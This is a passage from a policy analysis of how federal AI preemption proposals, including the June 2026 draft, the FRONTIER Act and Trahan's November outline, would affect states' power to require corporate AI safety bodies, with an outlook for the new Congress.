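Congress could also block state requirements without imposing a federal one. The Trump administration has wanted limits on state AI laws for some time, but its main efforts have not been statutes. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, argues that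 a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. An order alone can't, but the threat of a lawsuit can still affect a legislature. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a narrower law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits by xAI and the Justice Department against the original act.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted increasingly narrow limits on state AI regulation. Their June 2026 draft would have imposed a three-year freeze on state laws governing how developers build AI models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). States could still have passed generally applicable laws and regulated models after deployment, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking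 the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could override three existing state laws on frontier developers.

The FRONTIER Act, which they introduced in July, would bar only "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists these as risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would let state laws stand if they protect people more than the federal law does. She had not released the full text by the end of the month.

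| Version | Limit on the states | Probable effect on a state safety-body mandate |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | No laws on how developers build frontier models, for three years | Blocks a veto over training; a veto over release is uncertain |
| July bill | No new duties on transparency, outside audits or incident reports | Spares the body itself, but perhaps not its audits and reports |
| November outline | No laws weaker than the federal one | Spares a body that adds to federal protection |

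Under the July bill, Larkspur's lawyers would argue that a committee's duty to hire outside evaluators is an auditing requirement. The state would answer that it is regulating who decides on a release, which is not one of the three areas. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, says the bill "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies", and either side could quote that. The state has the better reading, but it would be wise to put the veto and the audits in separate sections of its statute, so that a court could strike down one and keep the other.

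The July bill exempts generally applicable law, so stockholders could still bring oversight suits under ordinary fiduciary law. The exemption would not cover a Delaware amendment aimed only at frontier developers.

The July bill would also let the federal government suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the bill's text, a final order would last up to 90 days and the government could renew it (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan's summary describes this as the only way a federal actor could restrict a model on those grounds. As described, that limit applies to federal actors, so it would not by itself prevent a state from giving a company's own committee a similar power.

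#### After the November elections

Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the old Congress ends. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action on the bill by September 9 except referral to two committees. Trahan may advance her new version without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes, according to Lau and colleagues, who cite Politico.

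Democrats would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto any bill that passed. If every member voted, overriding him would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new majorities to press for legislation on frontier model safety but calls the scope and timing uncertain.

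Democrats are unlikely to pass a law that blocks stronger state rules, and Trump is unlikely to sign one that encourages them. States will probably still be free to require safety bodies in 2027, though the task force could sue them. Some states may try, since Democrats took full control of six more state governments.

State Republicans have their own reasons to resist a federal freeze. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, plans to reintroduce a bill on safety protocols, incident reports and whistleblowers. He told a panel in December that a three-year freeze would be too long because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Yet Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. This division makes sense if Congress acts, since Utah can't protect its power grid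 by regulating only the companies that operate in Utah.
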